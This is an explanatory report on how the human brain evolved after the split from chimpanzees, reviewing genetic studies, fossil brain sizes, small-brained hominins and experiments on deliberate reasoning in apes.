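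The exchange is strong evidence that these four letters changed brain growth after the split. If changes each added 6% and their effects multiplied, about 16 would account for the two-and-a-half-fold difference in cortical neurons. Nobody knows whether the difference evolved that way. A 2026 study of human progenitors, *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, contrasts a few genes with large effects and many regulatory changes with small ones, and identifies several hundred regions that differ between species.

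Another region, HAR123, differs from the chimpanzee version at nine of its 442 DNA letters. In *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) gave human stem cells the chimpanzee version. The cells still formed neural progenitors, but more of them stayed at an earlier stage, and they later produced a different ratio of neurons to glia. Mice without HAR123 were less flexible in their thinking. These mice had lost a switch that all mammals except the egg-laying ones seem to share, so the result shows that the region matters for flexible thinking, but not that the human version improves it.

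Some HARs affect neurons. Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity* reports that Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues tested 20 HARs and their chimpanzee counterparts in neurons from both species. Several of the HARs controlled genes differently in the two species. Changing a single DNA letter in one of them raised the activity of the gene SOCS2 and increased the growth of neurites, the projections that become a neuron's wiring. Gadye reported that human neurons in the study grew several neurites, while chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two but grew more when they received human HARs. These were young neurons in a dish, so the results do not show how the adult brains differ.

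The newest findings often lack a comparison with chimpanzees. In 2026, *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* reported that silencing a HAR that controls the gene ROCK2 made human neural precursors multiply more. A computer prediction suggests that the human version of a DNA letter in this HAR weakens its effect on the gene. Earlier work on another gene, PPP1R17, compared humans with macaques, ferrets and mice. The Allen Institute reported that adding more of the gene's product slowed the division of mouse brain cells. Because the comparison did not include chimpanzees, it cannot show whether the change happened after the split.

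### Slower development and denser synapses

The gene SRGAP2 affects synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It helps them mature and limits how many form. Human ancestors gained a shortened copy, SRGAP2C, whose protein binds to the original protein and causes cells to break it down. As a result, synapses mature more slowly and more of them form.

In *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* (2022), Schmidt and Polleux report that they and their colleagues gave mice the human gene SRGAP2C. Neurons in the upper cortex then received more connections from other cortical neurons and responded more reliably to touches on the whiskers. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart. The experiment bears on the period after the split because no other living ape has this gene. Its importance in people is less certain. Some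 people with no working SRGAP2C are healthy, perhaps because a similar copy, SRGAP2B, can compensate for its absence.

Synapses develop slowly in chimpanzees as well as in humans. Their density in the cortex peaks at about three months of age in macaques but at three to five years in chimpanzees, and both species reach adult levels by the end of adolescence. In humans the peak is broader, and the brain keeps removing surplus synapses into the third decade of life. Much of the delay relative to monkeys therefore seems to have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

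Part of the remaining difference comes from the cells themselves. When researchers transplanted human and chimpanzee neurons into rodents, the human neurons at first grew dendrites, the branches that receive signals, more slowly, but these ended up more complex. The human neurons also took longer to show mature electrical activity. Lancaster suggests calling such a delay "bradychrony", or slowed time, to distinguish it from cases where adults keep juvenile features.

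Slow development can also produce more neurons. In organoids grown from human, chimpanzee and gorilla cells, the earliest progenitors multiplied quickly before changing into a slower-dividing type, and the human cells changed later. Researchers reproduced this difference by altering the activity of the gene ZEB2, though nobody has shown that mutations in ZEB2 caused it. If every early progenitor divided once more before producing neurons, the number of progenitors would double, so fewer than two extra rounds of division could account for all the additional neurons humans have compared with chimpanzees.

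The reason human cells develop slowly is unclear. Studies comparing them with mouse cells found that human cells break down proteins more slowly, take longer to change how they produce energy, and keep a chemical brake on the genes for maturation. Chimpanzee cells might share these features, since the comparison was with mice.

### Are human neurons different?

Humans do not seem to have a new kind of neuron. Song and colleagues report that most types of brain cell, and their proportions, are similar even between mice and humans. Researchers compared the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the commenter associated with deliberate thinking, in humans and other primates, and found every human neuron type in at least one other species. The only cell type they found solely in humans was a variety of microglia, the brain's immune cells. Researchers have proposed that other cell types are unique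 to humans, such as the rosehip neuron, but when Lancaster reviewed the evidence, they had compared that neuron only with mouse cells.

Neuron types that humans share with other primates have more connections in humans. Their dendrites are longer and more branched than those of chimpanzees, with up to 40% more synapses per unit length. A survey of two cortical areas in 25 primate species found the most synapses per neuron in humans. Lancaster cites a fourfold increase over chimpanzees in dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses. If the density is 40% higher, human dendrites would have to be nearly three times as long to reach a fourfold total, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

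The most striking electrical differences come from comparisons with rodents. Two neurons in human cortex can fire further apart in time than two in rodent cortex and still strengthen their connection. One order of firing weakens connections between human neurons but not between rodent ones. Some human dendrites can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called "exclusive or" (XOR) that a single simple model neuron cannot perform. The effect of firing order on connections is close to what this report means by a learning rule, but without the same recordings from chimpanzees, we cannot tell whether the human version arose in the last few million years.

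An active neuron produces a protein called FOS, which switches on other genes and so helps experience change the cell. Song and colleagues cite work on laboratory-grown neurons in which the DNA switches associated with FOS differed substantially between humans and chimpanzees. The same experience could therefore change the two species' neurons differently. But many changes in regulatory DNA have no effect, so these differences may not affect learning.

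### What would count as a new design

Most of these findings fall into four groups. The table lists evidence from apes separately from comparisons that could reflect much older changes. The human-only genes are recent, even those that researchers tested in mice.

| Change | Evidence from comparisons with apes | Known only from comparisons with rodents or monkeys | Would it be a new design? |
|---|---|---|---|
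| More neurons | Longer early growth in organoids; faster progenitor growth with human HARE5 | Different activity of PPP1R17 | No |
| Longer development | Slower maturation of transplanted neurons; longer pruning of synapses | Slower protein breakdown and change in energy production | Only if it changes how the brain learns |
| Altered cells | More synapses and branches; differences in switches associated with FOS | Different timing rules for strengthening connections | Yes, if the learning rule changed |
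| New circuits | Stronger links among association areas | More distinct cortical areas | Yes, if the circuit plan changed |

The evidence for new circuits comes from brain scans cited by Schmidt and Polleux. Humans have more connectivity than chimpanzees between association areas that combine several kinds of information. If the tethering hypothesis is right, brain growth alone might have produced some of this extra connectivity.

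It is reasonable to see these changes as adjustments to existing systems. NOTCH2NL and HARE5 strengthen old growth signals, while SRGAP2C reduces the activity of an old gene. In *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee*, Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) identified 2,963 genes that HARs contact in both human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. This suggests that many of the changed switches are still connected to the same genes. This finding and the shared neuron types fit the view that humans mainly have more of what apes have.

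Some of the switches are new, however. *Adaptive sequence divergence forged new neurodevelopmental enhancers in humans* reported that rapid changes had created enhancers in the developing cortex that are unique to the human lineage. Many of the fast-changing regions that act as enhancers came from DNA that previously had no apparent function. A new switch may only make an old process run longer, so it does not necessarily create a new way of computing.

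The other possibility is that a small change in how a brain learns alters what it can learn. If synapses stay immature for longer, early experience has more time to shape them, and if each neuron combines more inputs, it may detect patterns that an ape's neuron misses. Schmidt and Polleux suggest that small changes inside cells can affect whole circuits, and that this may help explain how the human brain evolved so quickly. The results from SRGAP2C mice make the idea plausible, but those mice were more successful at learning to distinguish textures, which is much simpler than reasoning in steps.

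Researchers could first test whether the learning rule differs between species. They could grow human and chimpanzee neurons from stem cells, let them mature in rodents, then vary the interval between the firing of connected neurons and measure how much each connection strengthened or weakened. If the two species followed the same curve but one learned faster, a setting would have changed. If an interval that strengthened connections in one species weakened them in the other, the rule would have changed. Editing the suspected DNA letters to the human version in chimpanzee cells, and to the chimpanzee version in human cells, would test whether those letters were responsible.

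Even if researchers found a different learning rule, it might not matter for thought. To test whether it does, they could compare animals with the human version of HARE5, animals with SRGAP2C, animals with both, and unaltered animals, training all four groups until none improved further. If the SRGAP2C animals only reached the usual limit sooner, the gene would have changed how fast they learned. If they mastered a kind of problem that the others never did, it would have changed what they could learn. If only the animals with both changes succeeded, that would suggest that extra neurons and altered learning depend on each other. A failure in mice would be harder to interpret, because a changed learning process might help only in a much larger brain.

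## Fossils, small human brains and differences between people

Nobody can breed a person with an ape-sized brain to see whether they reason, but fossils and living people provide rougher tests. Some of our extinct relatives had brains little larger than a chimpanzee's, others had brains as large as ours, and brain size varies considerably among people today. If size is the main cause of deliberate reasoning, larger brains should go with better reasoning both among our extinct relatives and among living people.

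### When the brain grew

Brains rarely fossilise, but a skull preserves the space that held one. Researchers measure the volume of that space using a cast, called an endocast, or a reconstruction from scans. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects the averages below and gives a chimpanzee average of 405 millilitres for comparison.

| Species | Approximate age (years ago) | Average volume (millilitres) | Skulls |
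|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
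| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | after 45,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains slightly smaller than a living chimpanzee's. Some four million years later, the brain of *Australopithecus* was less than 100 millilitres larger than theirs. About nine-tenths of the total increase came after that, nearly all of it in roughly the last two million years.

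*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens and found two periods when brain size increased. The first ran from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and the second from 700,000 years ago almost to the present. Brain size hardly changed between these periods or for more than a million years before the first.

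Selection had ample time for this growth. Averaged over 3.2 million years, brain volume rose by only about 0.001% per generation. Gingerich infers from the same fossils that the short-term change was about 1.5% per generation, up or down, which is typical of the rates biologists measure in living populations. If every change had been an increase, the brain could have tripled in under 100 generations.

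Researchers disagree about whether hominin brain size increased in jumps. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 specimens using 1,000 possible family trees and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species. We would expect gradual growth if selection favoured many small genetic changes that each made the brain slightly larger. Jumps would be more compatible with a reorganisation of the brain that came with each new species.

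At Worden's rate, selection could have added only about one kilobyte of brain design in two million years, though sexually reproducing species can exceed that rate. This shorter period makes a new design less likely only if the design evolved as brains grew larger. A new learning rule would leave no trace on a skull, and it could have spread during the four or five million years when hominin brains stayed near ape size.

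### Tools, fire and symbols

The oldest stone tools do not fit a simple link between brain size and ability. According to Tattersall and colleagues, hominins were striking sharp flakes from stones before about 2.8 million years ago, something living great apes do not do in the wild. The makers were probably australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its close relatives), whose brains did not get larger at the time or soon afterwards. One of them, *Australopithecus garhi*, lived 2.5 million years ago and had a brain of 450 millilitres. Its fossils were found near animal bones with cut marks.

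After that, the records of brain size and toolmaking agree better. Handaxes appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago, during the first period of brain growth. Toolmakers then made few conceptual advances while brain size stayed level. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which had a larger brain, left the first evidence of shelters, throwing spears and stone points fixed to handles.

Fire fits less neatly, because Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026), in *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities*, date its earliest widely accepted use to about a million years ago, when brain size was stable, and its habitual use to 420,000 years ago, when brains were growing. Such dates give only the latest possible time for each invention, since most hearths and nearly all wooden tools have disappeared.

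Brain size and behaviour match least well in the last 300,000 years of the fossil record. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of 1,375 and 1,467 millilitres, as large as those of people today. Tattersall and colleagues date the first symbolic behaviour to only about 100,000 years ago. Since the late Ice Age, the average brain has shrunk by about 11%, while people invented farming, writing and mathematics.

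Tattersall and colleagues attribute this to a change in how people think. They propose that the brain was reorganised when *Homo sapiens* first appeared, that people invented language much later, and that thinking in symbols then needed less brain tissue than the older, intuitive thinking. They infer this mainly from the order of events, and brains may have shrunk for other reasons. Whatever the cause, brain growth cannot explain what people achieved while their brains were shrinking. Someone who favours scaling has to say that the brain was already large enough, and that accumulated culture made the later achievements possible.

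### Signs from 40,000 years ago

Some of the best-measured early signs come from caves in southwestern Germany, where people carved ivory figurines, tools and flutes between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) analysed more than 3,000 notches, dots, crosses and other signs on about 260 of these objects.

They measured how varied and unpredictable each sequence was. One measure, entropy, is the average information per sign, in bits. If each type of sign makes up a share p of a sequence, the entropy is the sum of −p · log₂ p over all the types. One object carries two crosses, then eight notches, then four notches. If the gaps between the groups are counted as signs, the sequence has an entropy of 1.06 bits per sign, compared with 3.29 for a short phrase in written Basque. A related measure, the entropy rate,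 also takes the order of the signs into account and is lower when patterns repeat.

Bentz and Dutkiewicz gave these measures, along with two simpler ones, to classification programs. The programs could tell the cave sequences from modern writing almost perfectly. But they could not reliably distinguish them from the earliest proto-cuneiform, which people in Mesopotamia pressed into clay between 3500 and 3350 BC, mainly to record numbers. The cave carvers also followed conventions. They put crosses on horses, mammoths and tools but never on human figures, and they never put dots on tools. The sequences on figurines had an entropy rate about 15% higher than those on tools.

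Bentz and Dutkiewicz conclude that these people already had the information capacity to create a system like the earliest proto-cuneiform. Their finding is good evidence of shared conventions, but only indirect evidence of reasoning. Rows of repeated notches have low entropy whether they were made to count animals or to decorate a flute, and nobody can read the cave signs.

The cave signs kept roughly the same information density for 10,000 years and then disappeared, whereas proto-cuneiform developed into full writing in about 1,000 years. Bentz and Dutkiewicz attribute the faster change to a growing economy that needed more signs and trained scribes. Both peoples were *Homo sapiens*, so a larger brain probably doesn't explain the difference.

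### The shape of the frontal lobes

Endocasts sometimes preserve faint impressions of the brain's folds. The folds around Broca's area, which is important for speech, are arranged differently in humans and chimpanzees, so fossils can help date the change. In *The primitive brain of early Homo*, Ponce de León, Bienvenu and colleagues (2021) found that the earliest members of our genus, in Africa and at Dmanisi in Georgia, still had ape-like frontal lobes. African fossils younger than 1.5 million years and all *Homo erectus* fossils from Southeast Asia had a more human arrangement.

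Beaudet and de Jager (2023), in *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora*, tested this on a Kenyan fossil at least 1.87 million years old. They chose it because its impressions are unusually clear. It also had the chimpanzee's arrangement. An early estimate put its brain at 750 to 800 millilitres, nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but the skull is too incomplete for a reliable figure.

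In these fossils, the brain grew before its frontal lobes took on a human arrangement. The two fossil studies are fairly strong evidence that the human brain did more than expand, but growth could still have caused the change in shape. Beaudet and de Jager say researchers need to examine how much brain size affects the folds. A species with human-like folds and a small brain would be evidence that size was not responsible.

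### *Homo naledi*

*Homo naledi*, which cavers discovered in South Africa in 2013, may be such a species. It lived about 335,000 to 241,000 years ago, late enough to overlap with Neanderthals and perhaps with our own species. Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026), in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, give its brain a volume of 465 to 610 millilitres, within the range of gorillas, but report folds around Broca's area much like those of humans. They also found that the most complete endocast was closest in overall shape to those of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80% larger. They caution that the wide frontal region may reflect how the brain sat above the eye sockets.

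The dispute about *Homo naledi*'s behaviour is much fiercer. The bones lay in chambers 30 metres underground and more than 80 metres from the nearest entrance, in complete darkness. Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* that the species dug shallow holes there and buried its dead. Parts of some skeletons were still joined and held in place by sediment, so sediment must have covered the bodies before they decayed. Berger and colleagues think neither slumping earth nor a natural hollow can explain this.

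Critics who examined an earlier version of the burial claim found no convincing evidence for it, according to Live Science's *No scientific evidence that ancient human relative buried dead and carved art*. When the journal eLife published the final version, its ratings of the evidence included both "convincing" and "incomplete".

Xinhua's *South African study finds no male markers in ancient human fossils* (2026) reports that researchers tested 23 teeth from at least 20 individuals and found no trace of a protein linked to the male Y chromosome. If males and females had been equally likely to end up in the chambers, the chance that all 20 would be female is about one in a million. Berger thinks the living chose whom to place there. The population might instead have lost the gene for the protein, though the researchers consider this unlikely. Even if females did outnumber males there, that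 would not establish burial, since females might have used the cave more often and died there.

If *Homo naledi* did carry its dead through those passages, it probably had to plan the route and perhaps bring a light. That would be the hardest case for the view that human reasoning needed only a larger brain, because a species with a brain no larger than a gorilla's would have planned in a way no ape is known to do. The evidence is still too contested to settle this. Cofran and colleagues note that many animals behave in special ways towards their dead.

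### *Homo floresiensis*

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain of 426 millilitres, measured from a single skull. Its discoverers credited it with using fire and hunting *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants. Researchers usually associate both behaviours with much larger brains.

Veatch and colleagues tested these claims on bones from Liang Bua, the cave where the species was found. They fed a goat carcass to a captive Komodo dragon to learn what its tooth marks look like, then searched for such marks, and for cuts from stone tools, on 3,155 pieces of *Stegodon* bone. The dragons had mostly bitten the parts with the most meat, while many of the cuts were on parts with little, so the dragons had probably eaten first and left scraps. None of the 4,240 rodent bones the team examined from the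 layers with *Homo floresiensis* were burned, compared with about 20% of the rodent bones from later layers with *Homo sapiens*.

That leaves toolmaking. *Combined organic biomarker and use-wear analyses of stone artefacts from Liang Bua* reports that the tools resemble both some of the oldest African types and those that modern humans made in the same cave until three or four thousand years ago. Simple stone tools are therefore a poor guide to how well their makers could reason. The Liang Bua tools do show that a hominin with an ape-sized brain could do something that apes don't usually do, as the australopiths had long before.

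The species' ancestry affects how much the case can prove. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* argues that *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large. If so, its brain shrank and it kept at least some of its ancestors' skills, perhaps because their brains had already been reorganised. Other researchers trace it to an earlier, smaller-brained hominin. *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* recounts that some have argued the most complete skeleton belonged to a modern human with a disorder such as microcephaly, an abnormally small head and brain. Several partial skeletons and a long sequence of layers make that hard to believe.

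### Neanderthals

The Neanderthal brain was about 6% smaller than that of late Ice Age *Homo sapiens* and slightly larger than the average human brain today. If size is what matters, Neanderthals should have reasoned about as well as we do.

Neanderthals hunted large animals, used fire and buried at least some of their dead, although researchers have questioned several of the burials. Bentz and Dutkiewicz mention raven and hyena bones from the Neanderthal period whose regular incisions may record numbers. But objects with geometric signs became much more common in Europe only after *Homo sapiens* arrived.

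Neanderthals may have lacked some mental ability, in which case brain size was not enough. Or they may have had the ability but not the customs, like the *Homo sapiens* who lived long before the first clear symbols. Neanderthal brains also differed from ours. Cofran and colleagues cite several studies in which the cerebellum is relatively larger in modern humans, which could matter if the cerebellum helps to make practised thought automatic. The evidence for Neanderthal brain size is good, with 25 measured skulls, but there is no comparably direct evidence of how Neanderthals reasoned.

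### People with very small brains

Some people with microcephaly have brains close to an ape's in size. In the 1960s the linguist Eric Lenneberg wrote that people with a rare form of dwarfism had brains weighing about 400 grams, and that most of them could speak at least as well as a five-year-old. If he was right, a chimpanzee-sized brain can support simple language when it develops from human genes in a human family, so size alone would not explain why chimpanzees do not talk.

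These cases are the weakest evidence from small brains, because we have only clinical descriptions of a few patients, without neuron counts or careful tests of reasoning. People with brains this small usually have an intellectual disability, as we would expect if reasoning depended on brain size, but the disorder may also disrupt the brain in other ways. Speaking like a five-year-old does not require much deliberate reasoning, so the cases are better evidence about language than about System 2.

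### Brain size and test scores

Among living people, those with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.24 across more than 8,000 people and 0.28 in a single British sample of 18,426. A correlation of 0.28 means that brain volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Estimates reach 0.39 in healthy adults who took better tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a correlation of only 0.19 with fluid intelligence. This is the ability to solve problems without relying on prior knowledge, and it is probably the closest to System 2. The same paper notes that researchers have published strong correlations more often than weak ones.

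If one standard deviation of human brain volume is about 10% of the average, as Gingerich's figures imply, a chimpanzee's brain is about seven standard deviations below the human mean. If the trend among people continued down to that size, with a correlation of 0.28, a person with a brain that small would score about two standard deviations below average, an IQ of roughly 70. Someone with that score can usually talk, count and follow a simple plan. So either losing brain tissue does much more harm at small sizes than the trend among people suggests, or chimpanzees differ from us in something besides brain size.

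The link between brain size and test scores among people may not be a simple effect of size. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, yet their average scores differ very little or not at all. Other features of the brain, such as its connections, probably compensate for the difference in size.

A correlation across species can also be absent within each one. Püschel and colleagues found that hominin species with heavier bodies had larger brains, but that body mass did not predict brain size among members of the same species. Similarly, brain size could explain much of the gap in reasoning between humans and chimpanzees even though it explains little of the variation among people, whose brains differ far less in size than human and chimpanzee brains do. A learning rule that all people share would explain none of the variation in their test scores, but it could still be a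 large part of why humans reason better than chimpanzees.

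## Whether apes already reason deliberately

The more deliberate reasoning chimpanzees can already do, the less there is for a bigger brain or a new learning rule to explain. The commenter who applied the short-time argument to System 2 made an exception in case chimpanzees also have System 2. Anyone who rejects the argument could appeal to this exception, because the argument covers only abilities that appeared after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

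### Signs of deliberation without words

A chimpanzee cannot describe its reasoning, and a correct choice may come from habit. Researchers therefore test whether apes can hold back a ready response, weigh evidence, notice that they don't know something, and prepare for a later need, all of which System 2 lets people do. The usual rival explanation for success on these tests is associative learning, which would be System 1. An animal learns to repeat what it did before it got food, and to value whatever it saw or heard beforehand.

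Restraint is the weakest of these signs. Apes do well on the transparent-tube task, and Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe an experiment in which apes passed up a treat and took a tool that would later get them a better treat. The subjects were two chimpanzees and an orangutan, according to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*. But Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, points out that sunfish and shore crabs learn to ignore poor prey when better prey is plentiful, so restraint alone doesn't require deliberation.

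### Weighing evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue about one of them. The clue was either weak, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook the box, or strong, such as a view of the food inside. The chimpanzee chose a box, received the other kind of clue about the other box, and chose again. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary covering these experiments, reports that the 15 chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the stronger clue came second (p < 0.001 in both versions of the test).

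An ape that simply went to the box with the most attractive clue would do the same. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes three further experiments that are harder to explain this way. In one, the chimpanzees saw one box with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one that was empty. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue, so they had kept track of it. In another, they changed their minds more often after hearing a second piece of food drop into a box than after hearing the same rattle again. This suggests that they distinguished new evidence from repeated evidence, although the second piece of food may also have made the box a better prize.

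The last experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is the most convincing. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the stone or the picture undermined the first clue (p < 0.001). The leaf is an important control because an ape that gave up on a box whenever something inedible came out would have switched just as often for a leaf. The chimpanzees seem to have connected the stone with the sound they had heard earlier.

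Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts the chimpanzees with an amoeba following a chemical trail, which responds to evidence without reflecting on it. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, agreed that the chimpanzees were doing more than the amoeba, but he left open what form their thoughts take, which may be mainly pictures.

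### Ruling out a hiding place

If food is under one of two cups and the first is empty, the food must be under the second. Many animals choose the second cup, but they could do so simply by avoiding the empty one. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) describes a test designed so that avoiding the empty cup was not enough.

The first experiment tested whether chimpanzees know when they are guessing. An experimenter put a grape under one of two cups, sometimes behind a screen. After the chimpanzee picked a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape and let the chimpanzee choose again. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape in about 11% of trials when they had seen where the whole grape went, and in about 53% when they had not. Half a grape is worth the same on average as an even chance of a whole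 one, so we would expect an animal that knew its odds to take the half grape about half the time. The result counts against a theory that animals imagine a single outcome and treat it as fact.

In the test of exclusion, the experimenter showed the chimpanzee what was under the cup it had not picked. If that cup was empty, the grape had to be under the chosen one. If the grape was there, the chosen cup had to be empty, and the chimpanzee was better off taking half a grape instead. In the first version, the choices of eight chimpanzees did not differ significantly between the two cases (p = 0.152), although one chimpanzee, Velu, chose correctly in all 24 trials.

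An ape could also succeed in this version without reasoning, if it was drawn to the spot where it had just seen the experimenter remove a grape. To rule that out, Jones and Call put the half grape in a new place and made the experimenter's movements the same whether the other cup had held the grape or been empty. Nine chimpanzees then took the half grape in about 13% of trials when the other cup had been empty, and in about 71% when it had held the grape (p < 0.001). In the other 29% or so of trials where it had held the grape, they stayed with a cup that had to be empty. They did not improve with practice, which makes a learned habit less likely. Jones and Call acknowledge that the apes may have adjusted a rough sense of the odds instead of deducing where the grape was.

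### Looking before choosing

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews tests of whether animals can tell what they know, an ability called metacognition. In the best-known test, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the ape can bend down and look through them before it chooses one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they have not seen the food go in.

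When researchers made looking harder, the apes cut back on unnecessary looks but still looked when they needed to, which suggests they weren't simply searching until they saw food. In the one published test of how a better treat affects apes' looking, it made them look more. If they looked around only because nothing drew them to a particular tube, a better treat should have made them grab sooner. But they may just have liked looking at it.

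*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) tested whether apes also recheck something they already believe. Eighteen apes, along with children aged three and five, saw two treats through windows in two boxes and chose the one that looked larger. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second window, where lenses sometimes made the other treat look larger. Participants could look in from above before choosing again. Apes and five-year-olds looked more often when the two views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not. After conflicting views, participants were also more likely to look first into the box they had originally chosen, so they probably remembered the first view.

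When the contradiction came from a partner who chose the other box, even three-year-olds rechecked, but the apes ignored it. According to the conference summary, chimpanzees did take account of a competitor's choice when the competitor had evidence and they had none (p = 0.043). Apes may follow others when they have no evidence of their own, but give little weight to disagreement when they have some.

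None of this proves that apes know they are uncertain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and his co-authors have argued that ignorance may make an animal curious or anxious, and that the animal may act on this feeling without recognising what it is about. Research on monkeys gives some reason to think that more than such a feeling is involved. Subias and colleagues cite studies of macaques with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region the commenter associated with deliberate thinking. These monkeys could still remember or perceive the right answer, but behaved as if they did not know it.

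System 2 depends on working memory, so a task that occupies working memory should disrupt System 2. In 2013 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues had rhesus monkeys do a memory task while judging how dense a pattern was. The memory task disrupted declining difficult trials more than it disrupted classifying patterns as medium density. Declining seems to have relied on working memory, as a System 2 process would. The same method could show whether chimpanzees need working memory to weigh evidence.

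### Saving a tool for later

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported the classic planning experiment in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus, then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape had to carry its choice to a waiting room, stay there for an hour and bring the tool back. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the group succeeded more often than by chance, and an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. After a 14-hour wait, a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts.

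Lind showed that associative learning can produce the same pattern. In his model, each stimulus has a learned value, w. When one stimulus leads to another, the learned value of the first changes by α(u′ + w′ − w), where u′ is the inborn value of the second, w′ is its learned value and α is the learning rate. Lind set the fruit's inborn value at 6 and α at 0.2. If all other values start at zero, the first success raises the value of the apparatus by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The next time the ape takes the tool to the apparatus, the value of the tool rises by 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24. After enough rewards, the tool is worth nearly as much as the fruit, and the ape picks it up because of that learned value.

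Lind ran the experiment with 500 simulated animals that could not imagine the future. They still preferred the right tool, and their scores roughly rose and fell with those of the real apes. The match does not show that the apes learned the same way, but it means that the apes' success is weak evidence of planning.

Mulcahy and Call had included a control for this explanation. Apes in the control received food for bringing the right tool back, without having to use it, but they rarely brought it. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the main experiment had carried the tool because they would need it. Lind's model fits this result least well, though he thought it unclear what an ape should do when the link between tool and food is so obscure. Because the apes in the control seldom brought the tool, they also had little opportunity to learn that bringing it led to food. A better control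 would withhold rewards during the test, so that the apes could not learn from them.

Later researchers looked for apes that prepared for the future without being trained to. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, studied Riau, a zoo orangutan who had begun, without training, to wedge a heavy raking stick into the fence between uses. Riau did this in 59 of 60 trials when more food was coming, but in only 1 of 12 after seeing that the food container was empty. Riau never hung up a lighter stick. The evidence comes from a single animal, however, and the waits lasted only a minute.

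*Apes produce tools for future use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015) reported that apes made tools in advance mainly when they would need them. This is hard to explain if the apes had simply come to value tools, because they should then have made them whether or not they would need them. Experiments in which apes had to save an object to trade with a person gave mixed results. In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), none of the chimpanzees saved the object to trade, though three planned ahead with a tool. *Great apes can defer exchange* later reported success in both chimpanzees and orangutans, but noted that the apes may have picked the object because trainers had often rewarded them for it. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) stated that there was still no consensus on whether animals plan for specific events.

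### Dual-process theorists on animals

Dual-process theorists were once confident that only humans reason deliberately. In 2003, for example, the psychologist Jonathan Evans described System 1 as old and shared with other animals, and System 2, which handles deliberate reasoning, as recent and distinctively human. Anyone who starts from that description already assumes that apes lack System 2.

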